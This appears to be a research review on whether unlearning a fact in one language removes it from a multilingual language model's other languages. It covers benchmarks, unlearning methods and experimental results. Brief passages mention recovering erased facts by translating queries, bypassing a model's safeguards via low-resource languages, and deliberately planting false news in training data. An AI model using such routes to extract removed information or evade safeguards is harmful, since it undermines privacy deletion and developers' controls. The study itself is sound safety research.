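# Does unlearning in one language remove knowledge in other languages? Evidence from multilingual language models

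## What unlearning is and how its transfer between languages is measured

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer gives out chosen facts or associations, without retraining it from the beginning. Many language models are multilingual, meaning that one network with one set of weights answers in English, Hindi, Turkish and many other languages. Researchers usually carry out unlearning with text in a single language, most often English. Experiments since 2024 have given conflicting results on whether the model then also stops giving the same facts in its other languages.

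### Reasons to make a model forget

Language models memorise parts of their training text and can repeat them. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite social security numbers and text from the Harry Potter novels as examples. They also worry that a model that knows biology well could help someone overcome an obstacle to making a weapon. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, and Zhang and colleagues take this right to cover information in training samples. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing particular records from removing diffuse content, such as national stereotypes, that nobody can trace to a single document.

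The obvious remedy is to remove the offending text from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Zhang and colleagues call this the best approach in principle but often intractable in practice, because it takes so much computation. Each new request would also require another run. Unlearning instead trains the existing model for a short time longer. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *TOFU* that the computation this takes should grow only in proportion to the amount of material to forget.

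A person who asks for facts to be erased presumably wants them gone in every language. If the model forgets them only in the language used for unlearning, anyone can recover them by translating the question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a route that attackers could use.

### The common experiment

Real people make poor test cases, since nobody outside the developer knows how often, or in which languages, the training text mentioned them. Most of the experiments therefore start from invented facts and follow the same steps:

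1. Researchers take a multilingual model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on questions and answers about people who do not exist. They may teach these facts in one language or in several.
2. They divide the invented people into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep.
3. They pick a source language and train the model to lose the forget set, using text in that language only.
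4. They put the same questions to the model in every query language and compare its answers with those it gave before unlearning.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 with each language as the source fills a grid of source languages against query languages.

The invented people nearly always come from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which Maini and colleagues built in English and others later translated. It contains 200 made-up authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 wrote the biographies from attributes fixed beforehand, including birthplace, year of birth, genre and the parents' occupations. These were needed because, in an earlier draft of 50 authors written without them, most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained "echoes" and "whispers". Such patterns come from GPT-4's training data, and a model under test could have used them to guess answers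 it had never learned. Fine-tuning teaches the facts thoroughly. It raised the word overlap between the answers of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98.

In the standard versions of the test, the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors and remember the rest. Two further sets of questions, on real authors and on general world facts, show whether unlearning has also damaged the model's knowledge of the real world.

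TOFU also provides a baseline for judging success, a second copy of the model that researchers fine-tune on the retain set alone, so it never learns the forget set. This retain-only model still assigns some probability to the true forget-set answers because some are easy to guess, and how easy depends on the language. In the ten-language version by Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, it gave those answers an average probability of 0.09 in English and 0.31 in Hindi, compared with 0.98 in both languages for the model fine-tuned on all the data. A score of 0.3 after unlearning would therefore indicate complete forgetting in Hindi, but in English it would mean that some knowledge remained.

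### The unlearning methods

Ordinary training lowers the loss. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens (words or fragments of words), the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, averaged over the answer's tokens. We write $L(S)$ for the mean loss over a set $S$ of questions and answers, $S_F$ for the forget set and $S_R$ for the retain set.

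Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set:

$$\max \; L(S_F)$$

Gradient ascent makes the correct answers less and less probable, and because the loss has no upper limit, it has no built-in stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show that an answer continues to change the weights about as much after the model has lost it as before. On TOFU, this led to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model drifted far from its starting point, its usefulness fell to zero and it produced gibberish.

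Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

$$\min \; -L(S_F) + L(S_R)$$

This raises the error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, but it only partly protects the retained knowledge. When Maini and colleagues used this method to remove 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the retained authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and answers about world facts hardly changed. The damage was greater for knowledge closer to the forgotten material. The same fact in another language might be closer still, which is one reason to expect some forgetting to transfer between languages.

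Negative preference optimization, or NPO, compares the model with a frozen reference copy. With $P$ for the probability that the model now gives to the forget-set answer, $P_0$ for the probability in the reference copy and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the method minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{S_F}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of each answer to be forgotten, with smaller updates as that probability falls. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = P/P_0$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The multiplier starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.18 when $r$ is 0.1 and about 0.02 when $r$ is 0.01. In a simplified mathematical model, Zhang and colleagues proved that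 the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. When they tried to remove knowledge of 10% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, NPO with an added retain-set term was the only method they tested that made the model forget convincingly and left it useful.

NPO is gentler than gradient ascent, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that it also removes the targeted data less strongly. This complicates comparisons between languages, because a harsher method can lower scores in a second language just by doing more damage to the model overall.

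Another family of methods trains the model to answer "I don't know". In the simpler version, Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of a hundred such phrases and fine-tuned the model on those pairs together with the retain set. Xiang and colleagues use direct preference optimization, which is normally used to fit models to human preferences. For each question, they mark a refusal as the better answer and the true answer as the worse one, and training raises the refusal's probability relative to the true answer's. A further term penalises any change in the model's behaviour on retain-set questions. The resulting model is fluent and easy to deploy, but a refusal is weak evidence that the information is gone. The model may have learned to decline while the fact remains in its weights, which researchers call suppression.

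### The measures

The most direct measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Raw probabilities shrink as answers grow longer, so Maini and colleagues normalise for length:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

The normalised probability of an answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a raw probability of about 0.35 and a normalised probability of 0.9. Normalising matters even more when comparing languages, because the same answer may take twice as many tokens in one language as in another.

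A model might lose the exact wording that it learned and still favour the truth. The truth ratio tests for this. GPT-4 rewrote each correct answer in other words and also wrote five false answers on the same pattern. For an invented author of historical fiction, Carmen Montenegro, one false version names romance as the genre. With $\tilde a$ for the reworded truth and $\hat a$ for a false answer,

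$$R = \frac{\text{mean of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over the false answers}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A low value on the forget set means that the model still assigns a higher probability to true answers than to false ones. The usable range can be narrow. In English, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues measured 0.48 for the model that had learned everything and 0.67 for the retain-only model. The gap on answer probability was much larger, at 0.98 versus 0.09.

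In the original TOFU test, forget quality is the p-value from a statistical comparison of the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain-only model. A value above 0.05 means that the two models do not differ significantly on this measure. None of the methods in the TOFU paper scored above 0.05 on the smallest task, forgetting two authors.

Model utility measures how well a model retains the knowledge it was not meant to forget. It combines answer probability, word overlap and a version of the truth ratio in which higher is better, each measured on the retained authors, the real authors and the world facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of these nine scores, which a single low score can reduce sharply. If eight scores were 0.9 and one were 0.05, the ordinary average would be 0.81 and the harmonic mean 0.31. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues leave out word overlap because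 it works badly for languages such as Arabic and Farsi, where one word can take many forms.

The remaining measure looks at what the model writes and judges whether it means the same as the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues use a separate multilingual model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For a written answer $x$ and a correct answer $y$, the score is

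$$\frac{P_{\text{implies}}(x,y)+P_{\text{implies}}(y,x)}{2}\,\bigl(1-P_{\text{contradicts}}(x,y)\bigr)\bigl(1-P_{\text{neutral}}(x,y)\bigr)$$

Two sentences score 0.81 if each implies the other with probability 0.9, with 0.02 for contradiction and 0.08 for neutral. A refusal or a made-up answer scores close to zero. Human raters, who were native speakers for every language except English, agreed with this score in 89% of cases overall, from 85% in Russian to 93% in Chinese. In the languages compared, word overlap agreed with the raters in only 62% to 68% of cases, while GPT-5 as a judge agreed most often, in 94% to 96%.

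Scores based only on written answers may overstate how much a model has forgotten. Maini and colleagues point out that a model can begin to answer wrongly while the true answer keeps its old probability. All these measures also average over many facts, whereas some later benchmarks track each fact across every language.

### Reading a source-by-query matrix

The numbers in the table below are made up. Each cell gives the probability of the forget-set answers, then the probability of the retain-set answers, each divided by its value before unlearning. Good unlearning makes the first number low and keeps the second near 1.

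| Source language | Asked in English | Asked in German | Asked in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.02 / 0.95 | 0.30 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
| German | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Hindi | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.90 |

The diagonal shows that unlearning worked in each source language. Unlearning in English also removed most of the forget set in German but left Hindi almost untouched, so forgetting transferred to German but not to Hindi. Transfer between English and German was asymmetric, since unlearning in German had a much weaker effect on English (0.75) than unlearning in English had on German (0.30).

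After unlearning in Hindi, the model's score on English questions falls to 0.40 for the forget set, but it also falls to 0.45 for the retain set. The model has become worse at answering English questions about all the invented authors, including those it was meant to remember. A study that reported only the forget-set scores would count this general decline as successful transfer.

The measured drop also depends on the starting score. Some studies report the drop in points rather than as a share of the starting score, so it can only be small in a language in which the model barely knew the facts. After Xiang and colleagues trained a model on the TOFU authors in English only, it scored 93 on the forget set in English and 14 in Chinese, so no unlearning method could have lowered the Chinese score by more than 14 points.

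### Two pictures of where a multilingual model keeps facts

The expected pattern in the grid depends on how the model stores facts. If it stores each fact once, in a representation shared by all its languages, unlearning in any language should remove the fact from all of them. Forget-set values should then be low across the whole grid, and the direction of transfer should hardly matter. Unlearning could also target the weights that the languages share, as one later method does. If the model instead stores the fact partly separately for each language, forgetting should stay near the diagonal and reach other languages only to the extent that their stored representations overlap.

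Research from 2025 on individual neurons, the small units inside a network, partly supports both pictures. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that a model's languages come to share a substantial portion of the neurons most closely tied to particular concepts, but that the sharing is uneven. When the researchers made a model generate text from such neurons, it tended to write in English or Chinese, regardless of which language's text had been used to find the neurons. Neurons found with Swahili text never produced Swahili. If high-resource languages dominate the shared neurons, asymmetric transfer would be unsurprising. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compares several model families and finds a higher proportion of shared neurons in models with greater multilingual ability. Studies of older or weaker models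 may therefore underestimate transfer in newer ones.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds neurons specific to one language or one culture, mostly in the upper layers, nearest the output. Persian and Danish had more of these neurons than English.

The two sets of findings are consistent if languages largely share the middle of the network but not the part that puts answers into words. Xiang and colleagues tested a model that had learned about the TOFU authors in English. It did badly when it was asked and had to answer in German, but its score rose by 61 points when it was asked in German and told to answer in English. The model could evidently retrieve the facts from a German question but had trouble expressing them in German.

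### What happens when researchers edit a fact in one language

The same problem arises in knowledge editing, a related field that aims to replace one fact with another, for example to update the name of a prime minister. A successful edit in English should also change the model's answer in Chinese.

*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) contains 1,010 false replacements for facts, written from Chinese history, literature and other subjects instead of translated from an English collection. After 1,000 edits in Chinese with MEMIT, a common editing method, Llama3-8B matched the new answers 63% of the time in Chinese and 20% in English. After the same edits in English, it matched them 75% of the time in English and 44% in Chinese. The 44% probably doesn't show partial transfer, because edits with another method, PMET, were largely ineffective in both languages and still scored about 43% in Chinese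 and 20% in English. Those seem to be the scores the test gives without an effective edit. The internal changes made by Chinese and English edits were also nearly at right angles to each other, and editing in both languages at once produced almost exactly their sum.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out why such edits fail to carry over. The editors they studied treat one layer of the network as a lookup table. The subject of the question arrives as a list of numbers, the key, and the layer returns another list, the value, which leads to the answer. An English edit adds a correction $r_1$ to the value that the English key retrieves. A question in a second language arrives with a somewhat different key and picks up only a fraction $\alpha$ of that correction. An edit made directly in the second language would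 have needed a correction $r_2$ of its own, so the shortfall is

$$r_2 - \alpha\, r_1$$

Perfect transfer requires $\alpha$ to be 1 and the two corrections to be the same. For English edits to Llama-3.1-8B with the editor ROME, $\alpha$ averaged 0.21 in German, 0.09 in Chinese, 0.03 in Hindi and 0.02 in Urdu. The corrections also pointed in different directions. In both German and Urdu, the part of $r_2$ at right angles to $r_1$ was about 0.9 times as long as $r_1$, and rescaling the English correction cannot supply that part.

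The effect on answers was clear with AlphaEdit, the editor that worked best in English. After English edits, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 97% of facts in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. ROME gave less regular results, and its English edits succeeded more often in German (73%) than in English (51%). Verma and colleagues then trained the model to give translated questions similar keys. In Urdu, $\alpha$ rose from 0.02 to 0.52 and the success rate from 47% to 59%, but success in German fell from 73% to 61%, and the mismatch in direction remained. They do not take these results as proof that the model stores facts separately for each language, because the layer an editor changes may not be where the model stores the fact.

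Unlearning may well transfer between languages more than editing does. An edit has to make the model give a particular new answer, whereas unlearning only has to stop it from giving the old one, and an imprecise change to the model might be enough for that. The editing results therefore don't set a firm upper limit on how much unlearning transfers, but they do give a reason to expect unlearning in English to affect German more than Hindi, Urdu or Chinese.

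## The first experiments, which found that unlearning in English was not enough

Two studies from June 2024 were the first to test whether unlearning carries over from one language to another. Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, made a multilingual model unlearn English sentences and found little effect on the same sentences in other languages. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Every Language Counts*, planted false news in a model in one language at a time, found that the false news appeared in its answers in other languages, and then tried to remove it. The final version of their paper was published in November 2025 as *Learn and Unlearn*.

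*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats both studies as the early work on the subject. Later researchers have tested the two studies' claims with other languages, newer models and invented facts. Xiang and colleagues, for example, found that forgetting transfers much more between some pairs of languages than others.

### Unlearning English sentences in small models

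Choi and colleagues used two families of open multilingual models, XGLM and BLOOM, each in two sizes, with about half a billion and about three billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their sentences came from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark with the same sentences in 206 languages, and 32 of them formed the forget set. They worked in ten languages: English, five others that they classed as high-resource (French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese), and four that they classed as low-resource (Basque, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili). They based these classes on how much text in each language the models had trained on. For BLOOM, the amount ranged from 485 gigabytes of English to 0.24 gigabytes of Swahili.

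They scored the sentences by memorisation accuracy, the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly as its first choice, given all the preceding tokens. After they unlearned the forget set in BLOOM using only English text, accuracy did not drop significantly in the other languages. They show the gap in a graph but give no figures in the text. They were concerned about attackers who switch to a low-resource language, a method that had already bypassed GPT-4's safeguards.

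However, the sentences were a poor stand-in for memorised facts. Before any unlearning, the larger BLOOM model predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English forget set and 36.6% of those in a separate English test set. It had therefore memorised the forget set no better than other sentences, and unlearning only made that set harder to predict. Predicting the next word of a Basque sentence also depends heavily on Basque vocabulary and grammar, which unlearning in English is unlikely to disturb. Even a model that stored each fact once for all its languages might have given the same result.

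### How LingTea works

Choi and colleagues' remedy, LingTea, unlearns the material in all the chosen languages in a single run. It uses two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, the student, while the other, the teacher, stays frozen as it was before unlearning. The teacher helps the student keep the rest of its knowledge. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks a language at random and takes forget-set and retain-set sentences in that language.
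2. On the forget-set sentences, gradient ascent lowers the probability that the student gives to each token.
3. On the retain-set sentences, the student and the teacher both predict each next token, and training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
4. The student also learns from the actual next tokens of the retain-set sentences, as in ordinary training.

The teacher's confidence sets the balance between copying the teacher and learning from the text. For a retain-set sentence of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, let $p$ be the student's probabilities and $p_0$ the teacher's. The loss for copying the teacher is

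$$L_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both copies give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. With $L_{\text{text}}$ for the ordinary training loss on the same sentence, the full retain loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \kappa\, L_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{text}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

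The weight $\kappa$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to the sentence's tokens. If that average is 0.6 for a French sentence, copying the teacher gets a weight of 0.6 and learning from the text gets 0.4. For a Swahili sentence with an average of 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the student learns mostly from the text when the teacher's Swahili is poor. The program calculates $\kappa$ for each sentence, so nobody has to set it for each language, and low-resource languages tend to get lower values. The weights affect only the retain set, and forgetting works the same way in every language.

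The table shows the results for the three-billion-parameter BLOOM model. Each cell gives memorisation accuracy on the forget set, then on the test set, in per cent. Good unlearning lowers the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

| Method | English | High-resource average | Low-resource average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8 / 36.6 | 35.1 / 35.7 | 27.2 / 27.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 25.5 / 35.6 | 24.1 / 34.5 | 15.0 / 25.2 |
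| LingTea, all languages together | 17.8 / 35.5 | 21.0 / 34.9 | 17.0 / 24.9 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 13.8 / 35.7 | 13.4 / 35.5 | 9.2 / 26.9 |

LingTea helped most in English. In the low-resource languages, where a weak teacher is the main problem, the simpler method led to slightly more forgetting. But LingTea did less damage there, measured by perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. On low-resource test sentences, perplexity rose from 155 to 233 with LingTea and to 312 with the simpler method. The adaptive weight also led to more forgetting than any fixed weight that Choi and colleagues tried.

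They ran a second test on facts from BMLAMA-53, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements such as "Paris is the capital of ___." The forget set contained 32 facts in nine languages. The larger BLOOM model completed 16 of them correctly in English before unlearning, and LingTea cut its score from 50% to 20%. In Hindi the model had completed only three correctly, and its score didn't change. In the smallest XGLM model, the English score fell only from 28% to 25%.

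LingTea unlearns in every language rather than making forgetting transfer between them, so it needs a translation of the forget set into each one. Choi and colleagues tested the method only in languages that they had used for unlearning, so their results don't show whether the material would remain accessible in other languages. The work also grows with the number of languages, since 32 sentences in ten languages amount to 320. When Choi and colleagues enlarged the forget set up to fourfold, the method could not lower accuracy on it any further.

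### How false news spread between languages

XGLM and BLOOM were trained on text in many languages, so Choi and colleagues could not tell which language a model had learned a given fact from. Lu and Koehn controlled this by adding the information themselves. They collected 100 real news articles and inserted a false claim into a copy of each. For an article about an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, the false claim was that some of the works contained subliminal messages.

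GPT-4 reworded the articles to produce 10,000 real and 2,000 false texts. The real texts stayed in English. A translation model translated the false ones into four languages that Lu and Koehn class as high-resource (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four they class as low-resource (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). They then trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Each copy was trained on the same real articles and on the false articles in one language, either English or one of the other eight, and then on 1,000 English questions and answers about the real news. A tenth copy was trained only on real news. The design simulates a case in which a developer's filters catch false claims in English but miss them in other languages.

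Lu and Koehn asked each model 100 questions in all nine languages about the false claims, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers repeated those claims. Human judgements on a sample of answers did not differ statistically from GPT-4's. The model trained only on real news gave almost no false answers, so the false claims in the other models' answers came from the planted articles.

Models repeated the false claims most often, in at least 60 of 100 answers, when asked in the language of the false articles. When the articles and the questions were in two different high-resource languages, the count often exceeded 40. With low-resource languages, the count was usually lower but typically still above 20. Lu and Koehn also report at least 20 false answers to English questions whatever the language of the articles, but this doesn't fit their figures for Hausa. The model trained on false news in Hausa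 repeated it in 82 answers in Hausa and in at most 11 in any other language.

These counts partly reflect how well the models handle each language, since a model that struggles to answer in Urdu will repeat fewer claims in Urdu, whether true or false. On questions about the real news, the models usually scored above 7 out of 10 in high-resource languages, but often not much above 4 in low-resource ones.

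### What remained after unlearning

Lu and Koehn then unlearned the false articles with gradient difference, using the real articles as the retain set. They stopped early if answers about the real news got more than 20% worse. When the false articles had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers across all query languages. A developer who tested only this case, which is the easiest, would conclude that unlearning in English is enough.

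The next table covers false articles originally in another language. It shows how much the number of false answers changed for each language used for unlearning.

| Unlearning text | Asked in English | Asked in the original language | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further fall | −63% | smaller fall, sometimes a rise |
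| Original language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | rise | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half original language | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

After unlearning in English alone, the model still gave almost half of its false answers when asked in the original language, and more training did not reduce them. Testing only in English would have made the unlearning look successful. The rises in low-resource languages were most noticeable in Armenian.

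The twenty other languages ranged from Spanish and Japanese to Aymara and Lingala. False answers fell in the three of them that Lu and Koehn checked, but rose in the nine languages of the main experiment. They interpret this as unlearning finding shortcuts that block the information in some languages and push it into others. The counts alone cannot establish this. Training on the retain set kept reinforcing the real versions of the same articles, which share most of their text with the false ones, and this may have made the model more likely to generate text about those articles. A large percentage increase can also come from a small count. If a model began with 10 false answers, a rise of 117% would take the count to about 22.

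Unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language worked best. For example, a model that had learned false news in German also stopped repeating it in Urdu, although the unlearning text contained no Urdu. Forgetting can evidently spread to languages not used in the unlearning, provided the training covers the right pair of languages. LingTea, by comparison, unlearns in every language it is meant to cover.

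The mixture also preserved the model's general ability. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions and tested the resulting model on translated maths and science questions.

| Share answered correctly | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in Urdu | Asked in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 77% | 64% | 30% |
| After unlearning in English only | 85% | 67% | 43% | 27% |
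| After unlearning in the original language only | 67% | 30% | 26% | 7% |
| After unlearning in both | 92% | 75% | 63% | 30% |

Unlearning in the original language alone severely damaged the model. Some of the 84% fall in false answers in low-resource languages may therefore have happened because the model could no longer answer properly. But damage can't explain the whole pattern, because accuracy in Chinese also fell by more than half, yet false answers in high-resource languages barely changed.

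To use the mixture, a developer has to know which language the false information came from. Lu and Koehn suggest translating the text into several languages and looking for unusually low perplexity. For the false articles in Armenian, perplexity was 3.4 in the original Llama 3 and 1.1 in the model trained on them. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. Lu and Koehn also report that a mixture of more languages works as long as it includes English and the original language.

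### The spread of knowledge and the spread of forgetting

Lu and Koehn's experiment supports two separate claims. The first is that a model can learn something in one language and repeat it in another. The evidence is the false answers before any unlearning, which were nearly absent in the model that saw only real news. The second claim is that forgetting does not spread equally to all languages, and the evidence is the changes after unlearning.

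If a model has read about an event in both French and English, it may have learned about the event separately in each language. Unlearning in English could then leave the French knowledge intact, but this would not show that knowledge spreads between languages while forgetting does not. Separate learning could also explain Choi and colleagues' results. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) later kept some languages out of both the learning and the unlearning, to distinguish knowledge that had spread from knowledge learned separately.

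Knowledge and forgetting spread differently, most clearly between English and the original language. The false news had passed from the original language into English. Unlearning in English then removed 90% of the false answers in English but only 55% in the original language. Unlearning in the original language removed 97% of the false answers there but none in English, where the number rose slightly, so the information in English no longer depended on the language it had come from.

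This result is consistent with a model that can reach the information by two partly separate routes, one through English and one through the original language. If the model stored each fact once for all languages, unlearning in either language alone should have worked in all nine. Nine separate copies would not explain the result either, because unlearning in two languages cleared the other seven.

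### The explanation from training data

To find out why English unlearning worked better for high-resource languages, Lu and Koehn checked which languages the models had answered in before unlearning. They excluded cases where the question or the false articles were in English, or where both were in the same language. An answer could contain more than one language. For questions about the real news in high-resource languages, 89% of the answers contained English and 3% contained the language of the false articles. For those in low-resource languages, the figures were 63% and 19%. For questions about the false news, 62% of the answers to high-resource questions contained English and 30% contained the language of the false articles. Answers to low-resource questions often contained the language of the false articles.

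Lu and Koehn conclude that a model answering a question in a high-resource language draws on knowledge that has already passed between languages, which unlearning in English can remove. For a question in a low-resource language, they conclude that the model draws on knowledge still tied to the original training text, so unlearning has to use the language of that text. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues describe this explanation as based mainly on resource availability, the amount of text that exists for each language.

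Some later evidence supports a link between the answer language and forgetting. Xiang and colleagues told their model to reply in the language in which it had learned the facts. The language pairs for which this improved answers more also tended to show more transfer of forgetting, with a correlation of 0.50. This supports the idea that a model can use shared knowledge to answer questions in different languages, but it does not show that the amount of training data determines which languages share that knowledge.

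Lu and Koehn's design rules out some other explanations. All nine models started from the same base, saw the same stories and received the same number of false texts, so the differences between them must come from something about the languages, including how well the base model already knew them and how good the translations were. The two groups do not divide neatly by alphabet, since Chinese and Russian are in the high-resource group, while Javanese and Hausa, usually written in the Latin alphabet, are in the low-resource group.

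However, Lu and Koehn's experiment cannot isolate the effect of the amount of training data, because they did not vary it for any language. They compared four languages with plenty of text and four with little, but these languages also differ in grammar, vocabulary and similarity to English. German and French, two of the high-resource languages, are fairly close relatives of English. A direct test would train several models on different amounts of Armenian text, for example, keep everything else the same, and check whether English unlearning worked better in Armenian as the amount grew.

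The experiment also gave English a special role, because every model was trained on the real news in English and then on answering questions about it in English. This may have encouraged answers in English and made English unlearning more effective. If the real articles and the practice questions had been in Russian, Russian might have had some of the same advantage. The results therefore don't establish how much of English's advantage comes from the large amount of English in Llama 3's original training.

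Similarity between languages is another possible explanation, but Lu and Koehn's results are mixed. False news spread less into English when its original language was less similar to English. But the benefit of unlearning in a close relative of the original language was unpredictable. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers from the model trained on false news in German, while unlearning in Hindi removed only 3 from the model trained on false news in Urdu. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues later found that forgetting transferred somewhat more between languages with similar sentence structure, and that it did not pass mainly through high-resource languages.

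## Removing invented facts in each of ten languages

Unlike Lu and Koehn, whose models all learned the real news in English, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues treated their languages alike. They taught one model about the 200 invented TOFU authors in ten languages, made it forget two of them in a single language, and then asked about those two in all ten. They repeated this for unlearning in each of the other languages. Their study, published in March 2026, also covers national stereotypes, for which unlearning in English did carry over to the other languages. For the invented authors, they conclude that the effects are "predominantly language-specific". Their figures support this well for one of their three unlearning methods and less well for the other two.

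### The model, the languages and the methods

The model was Aya-Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model with eight billion parameters. The languages are classed on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much text and other data each one has. English, French, Arabic and Japanese are in class 5; Russian, Farsi and Korean are in class 4; and Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian are in class 3.

Fine-tuning went through the questions five times in each of the ten languages. The forget set was TOFU's smallest, with 40 questions about two authors, and the other 198 authors formed the retain set. After fine-tuning, the model gave the correct answers about the two authors a length-normalised probability between 0.90 (Russian) and 0.98 (English and Hindi). Applying three unlearning methods in each of the ten source languages produced 30 unlearned models.

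Two of the methods were gradient difference and NPO. The third, which we call the KL variant, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

$$\min \; -L(S_F) + L(S_R) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p$ stands for the model's current predictions and $p_0$ for those of the original pretrained model. The penalty grows as the two diverge and is meant to preserve general language ability.

### What unlearning in English did to the other languages

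The table shows the probability of the forget-set answers when English was the source language. The last column gives the retain-only model's scores, which represent complete forgetting.

| Asked in | Before unlearning | Gradient difference | KL variant | NPO | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
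| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Hebrew | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

With gradient difference, the probability fell from 0.96 to 0.24 in French but only from 0.98 to 0.86 in Hindi. Hindi answers are easier to guess, so a fair comparison divides each fall by the largest fall one would want:

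$$\frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

On this measure, unlearning in English achieved 84% of complete forgetting in French and 18% in Hindi. In English, it went too far, reaching 0.00 instead of the retain-only level of 0.09.

NPO was much weaker. It left the English answers at 0.25, well above the retain-only level, and reached 33% of complete forgetting in French and 3% in Hindi.

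### Whether the effects are language-specific

The next table averages the results over all ten source languages. The first four numeric columns give the probability after unlearning divided by the probability before. The retain-only model would average 0.13 on the forget set. The last column applies the formula above to the 90 combinations in which the source and query languages differ.

| Method | Forget set, source language | Forget set, other languages | Retain set, source language | Retain set, other languages | Share of complete forgetting in other languages |
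|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 41% |
| KL variant | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 61% |
| NPO | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 10% |

NPO fits the description "predominantly language-specific" because it achieved 79% of complete forgetting in the source language and 10% elsewhere. The KL variant does not, because in 46 of the 90 combinations the forget-set answers lost more than half of their probability in a language not used for unlearning. Gradient difference falls between the two.

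Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues warn that unlearning in one language does not guarantee forgetting in others, and this holds for all three methods. Unlearning in one language brought another down to the retain-only level in only two cases, English and French, which were both at 0.06 after unlearning in Indonesian with the KL variant.

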